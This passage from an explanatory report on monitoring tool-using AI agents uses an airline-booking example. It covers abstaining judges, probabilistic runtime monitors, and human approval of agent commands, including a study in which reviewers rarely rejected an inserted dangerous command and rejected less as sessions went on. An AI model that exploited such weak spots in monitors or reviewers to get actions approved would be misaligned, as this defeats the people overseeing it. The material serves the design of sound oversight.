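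*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search before abstention. A judge model decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, searches the web if it is unsure, and abstains only if it is still unsure. With a permitted error rate of 20%, searching raised the share of cases that one 8-billion-parameter judge could decide from 7% to 82% on a difficult dataset. With a permitted rate of 5%, the judges decided at most 2% of cases on the two hardest datasets. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, many of the pages had changed, but average error rates stayed within their targets.

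The formal guarantee covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure picks the best pair from the same data. Badshah and colleagues report a more conservative version that corrects for this.

For Rule B, the equivalent of a web search is asking the customer. The airline also has to choose a suitable target for the error rate among accepted verdicts. A target of 5% would be meaningless in the worked example, because a program that always answers "yes" is wrong only 3% of the time. The threshold derived above requires an error rate of at most 0.5%. To establish that with 95% confidence, the airline would need about 600 accepted cases with no errors.

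A monitor should also do better than chance at choosing when to abstain, because even withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong ones. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* made this comparison for a rule-based monitor that abstained on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the agent answered 100 of those tasks wrongly. Abstaining on 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers, so the monitor did worse than chance.

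### Monitoring with missing or uncertain events

Monitoring research dealt with incomplete observations before language models became common. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) studies monitors that skip some events to save computing time. Its example is a Mars rover, with a rule that every command must eventually succeed without failing first.

A hidden Markov model describes the rover. It has states that can't be observed directly, and it gives the probabilities of moving between them and of seeing each event in each state. The monitor keeps a probability for every combination of a rover state and a state of the rule's automaton. When the monitor sees an event, the automaton moves as usual. When an event is missing, the monitor spreads the probability over the possible events according to the model. The probability that the rover complied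 is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations in which the rule holds.

The researchers simulated 200 sessions, trained the model on half of them and removed 47% of the events from the other half. They grouped the test traces by estimated probability of compliance and compared each group's average estimate with the share that complied. The average gap was 0.02, versus 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the missing events. The test was easier than real use because the software was told which command each missing event belonged to.

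Later work tackled the method's weaknesses. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) reports that the method takes a lot of computation when many events are missing. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) argues that such methods don't give a conservative estimate of risk. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) replaces each exact probability with a range, which suits a designer who doesn't trust the model's numbers. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) attaches probabilities to the events possible at each point in a protocol. In its example, a rover that misses a message assigns a 90% probability that it was a routine signal and a 3% probability that it was an order to stop.

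These methods suit an airline whose log sometimes loses messages. But when the message is "fine, whatever works", it has arrived and only its meaning is uncertain. *RM-VLM* (2026) addresses this kind of uncertainty for agents whose progress a vision-language model reads from images. It keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates it using the labeller's true and false positive rates for each proposition. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also tracks probabilities instead of a single state.

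Suppose the labeller marks the airline customer's first message as a yes. The agent hasn't proposed anything yet, so the airline gives real consent a prior probability of 1%. With the error rates from the worked example, the updated probability is:

```
(0.01 * 0.98) / (0.01 * 0.98 + 0.99 * 0.05) = 16.5%
```

The gate stays closed, whereas TRAC's progression would open it. But the update assumes that errors at different turns are independent. If the labeller made the same mistake on ten such messages, the update would overstate the probability that at least one was a real yes, putting it at 84%.

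### Sending doubtful cases to people

People also make mistakes when they review cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who reviewed an agent's requests to run commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the study to support a product change, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so airline staff might do better.

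The decline over a session is a reason to send people only the cases that the software can't settle. Anthropic's gate currently returns most blocked actions to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The software goes back to asking the user to approve each action only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

What an approval request shows may also affect whether people reject it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. Plans probably contain more to object to, but they also show the user what will happen. When the airline asks its customer to confirm, the screen should show that the airline will cancel both flights on booking K7QX2M and refund $412 to her credit card, with no gift card.
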